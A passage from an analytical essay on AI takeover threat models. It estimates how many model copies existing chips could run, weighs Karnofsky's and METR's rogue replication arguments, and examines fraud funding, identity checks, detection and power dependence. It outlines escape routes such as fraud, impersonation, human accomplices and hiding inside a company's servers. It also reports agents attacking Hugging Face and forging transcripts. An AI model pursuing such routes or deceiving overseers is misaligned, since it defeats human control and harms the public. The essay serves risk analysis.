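That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equivalent to more than 5% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans, comparable in size to our own, living on another planet and trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about them, even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

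Using training figures for 2026, a model that took 10^26 operations to train and needs 10^14 a second to run could have only about 32,000 copies running for a year on the compute used to train it. But AI companies now have many more chips than one training run requires. At 30% utilization, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could have run about 5 million of Karnofsky's copies at the end of 2025, and all the chips in the world could have run about 48 million. If the supply grew 2.6-fold a year, the world's chips could run more than 300 million copies by the end of 2027.

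So the hardware is approaching his numbers, although it belongs to many owners. His figure of 10^14 for human-level work is also a guess. The model in the table needs only about 3 × 10^12 operations a second per copy when generating text at full speed, but it may not be as capable as a person at everything that matters.

*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and treats the number of copies needed as a minor obstacle. When a company releases a new model, it immediately runs as many copies as its customers need, and the page estimates that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. If a million copies of some future model could take over, that many would probably be running soon after its release.

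Karnofsky's argument is persuasive about how fast copies can multiply, but his conclusion depends on his assumption that they would coordinate, and 200,000 copies answering unrelated questions are not an organisation. About 700 of OpenAI's agents did coordinate in the attack on Hugging Face, often clumsily, so the assumption is less far-fetched than it was in 2022. Millions of copies would still need to coordinate far better than those agents did to keep a shared plan secret.

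Such copies also wouldn't have to steal many chips, because their owners would have started most of them for profit. Karnofsky expects that AI systems that wanted to take over would behave well for a long time while companies made more copies of them and put them in charge of more and more. The theorem prover differs here too, because a company that ran a million copies of it would have no reason to let them manage anything.

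### Paying for chips

The other route is for agents to fund their own computing power. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, considers how agents that nobody controls could earn money, obtain chips and run more copies of themselves. These agents might begin as stolen or openly released models. METR found no decisive barrier to them multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

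Fraud is one possible source of income. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks someone to make a payment. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses from this fraud in 2023. If agents took 5% of that, they would have about $145 million a year. Renting an H100 costs very roughly $3 an hour, or $26,000 a year, so they could rent about 5,500 chips year-round. At the rates in the table, those chips could run about 60,000 copies with short inputs or 1,500 with very long ones.

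That would be an enormous workforce for a criminal gang but a small cluster for an AI company. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so $145 million would have covered less than a day and a half. Agents funded by fraud would find it very hard to match the leading developers' computing power, let alone exceed it. They could still do a lot of damage if the defenders' systems were no better than theirs.

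Running costs are low enough that an agent may not need to commit fraud. At 11 copies to a chip, each copy costs about 27 cents an hour. An agent that could do almost any paid remote work would cover that, as long as customers kept paying it and thousands of other copies did not drive down the price of the work.

### Detection, identity checks and shutdown

The agents would also have to keep their chips. Companies that rent out computers can ask customers to identify themselves and look more closely at large orders. Karnofsky replies that nobody has to turn up in person to rent a server, and agents could impersonate a customer or recruit people to sign for them. Identity checks would therefore work better against an agent acting alone than against one with a human accomplice. The checks could still make growth slower and more expensive, especially if chip sellers started checking their customers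 too.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone. Ten chips would need about 14 kilowatts, which a small office could supply. The 5,500 chips paid for by fraud would need nearly 8 megawatts, as much as about 6,000 American homes, and a million chips would need more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Agents could spread their chips over many sites, but a large model needs fast connections between chips, so each site would need enough chips to run at least one copy of the model.

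Governments would also know where to look. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These two governments could in principle inspect most of the large sites, but they would first have to know that something was wrong.

Today's agents might well give themselves away. In its June 2026 progress report, METR found them markedly weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. That result is encouraging, but it is six months old, and developers could improve these skills without meaning to, for example by training agents to test their customers' security.

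The hardest chips to protect in this way are the ones an AI company already runs. Agents there don't need to rent chips or pass an identity check, and their electricity use wouldn't look unusual. Karnofsky suggests that they might find security holes in the company's servers and appear to be doing their assigned work. OpenAI's agents forged parts of their transcripts in July, but the forgeries that investigators found were crude. If a company notices the problem and is willing to lose the income, it can switch off its own machines far more easily than a government can find 5,500 chips in a hundred buildings.

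### Power and repair

Even agents that controlled a large data centre would depend on people to keep it running. Chips need electricity and cooling, and they break. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, about one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software can restart a job or avoid a faulty chip, but somebody eventually has to replace the chip, and only a few factories can make a new one.

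A machine that harmed the people who run the power stations would soon lose the processors it already had, which is a serious objection to the simplest version of Minsky's story. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that an AI could use human infrastructure for as long as it needed to, and take over existing robots and factories to build its own. This may be right for a superintelligent system that planned well, but it adds years of manufacturing to a plan that people might notice.

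Less capable agents, however, might disable a power station before working out how much they depend on it, and the harm would already be done when their own chips stopped.
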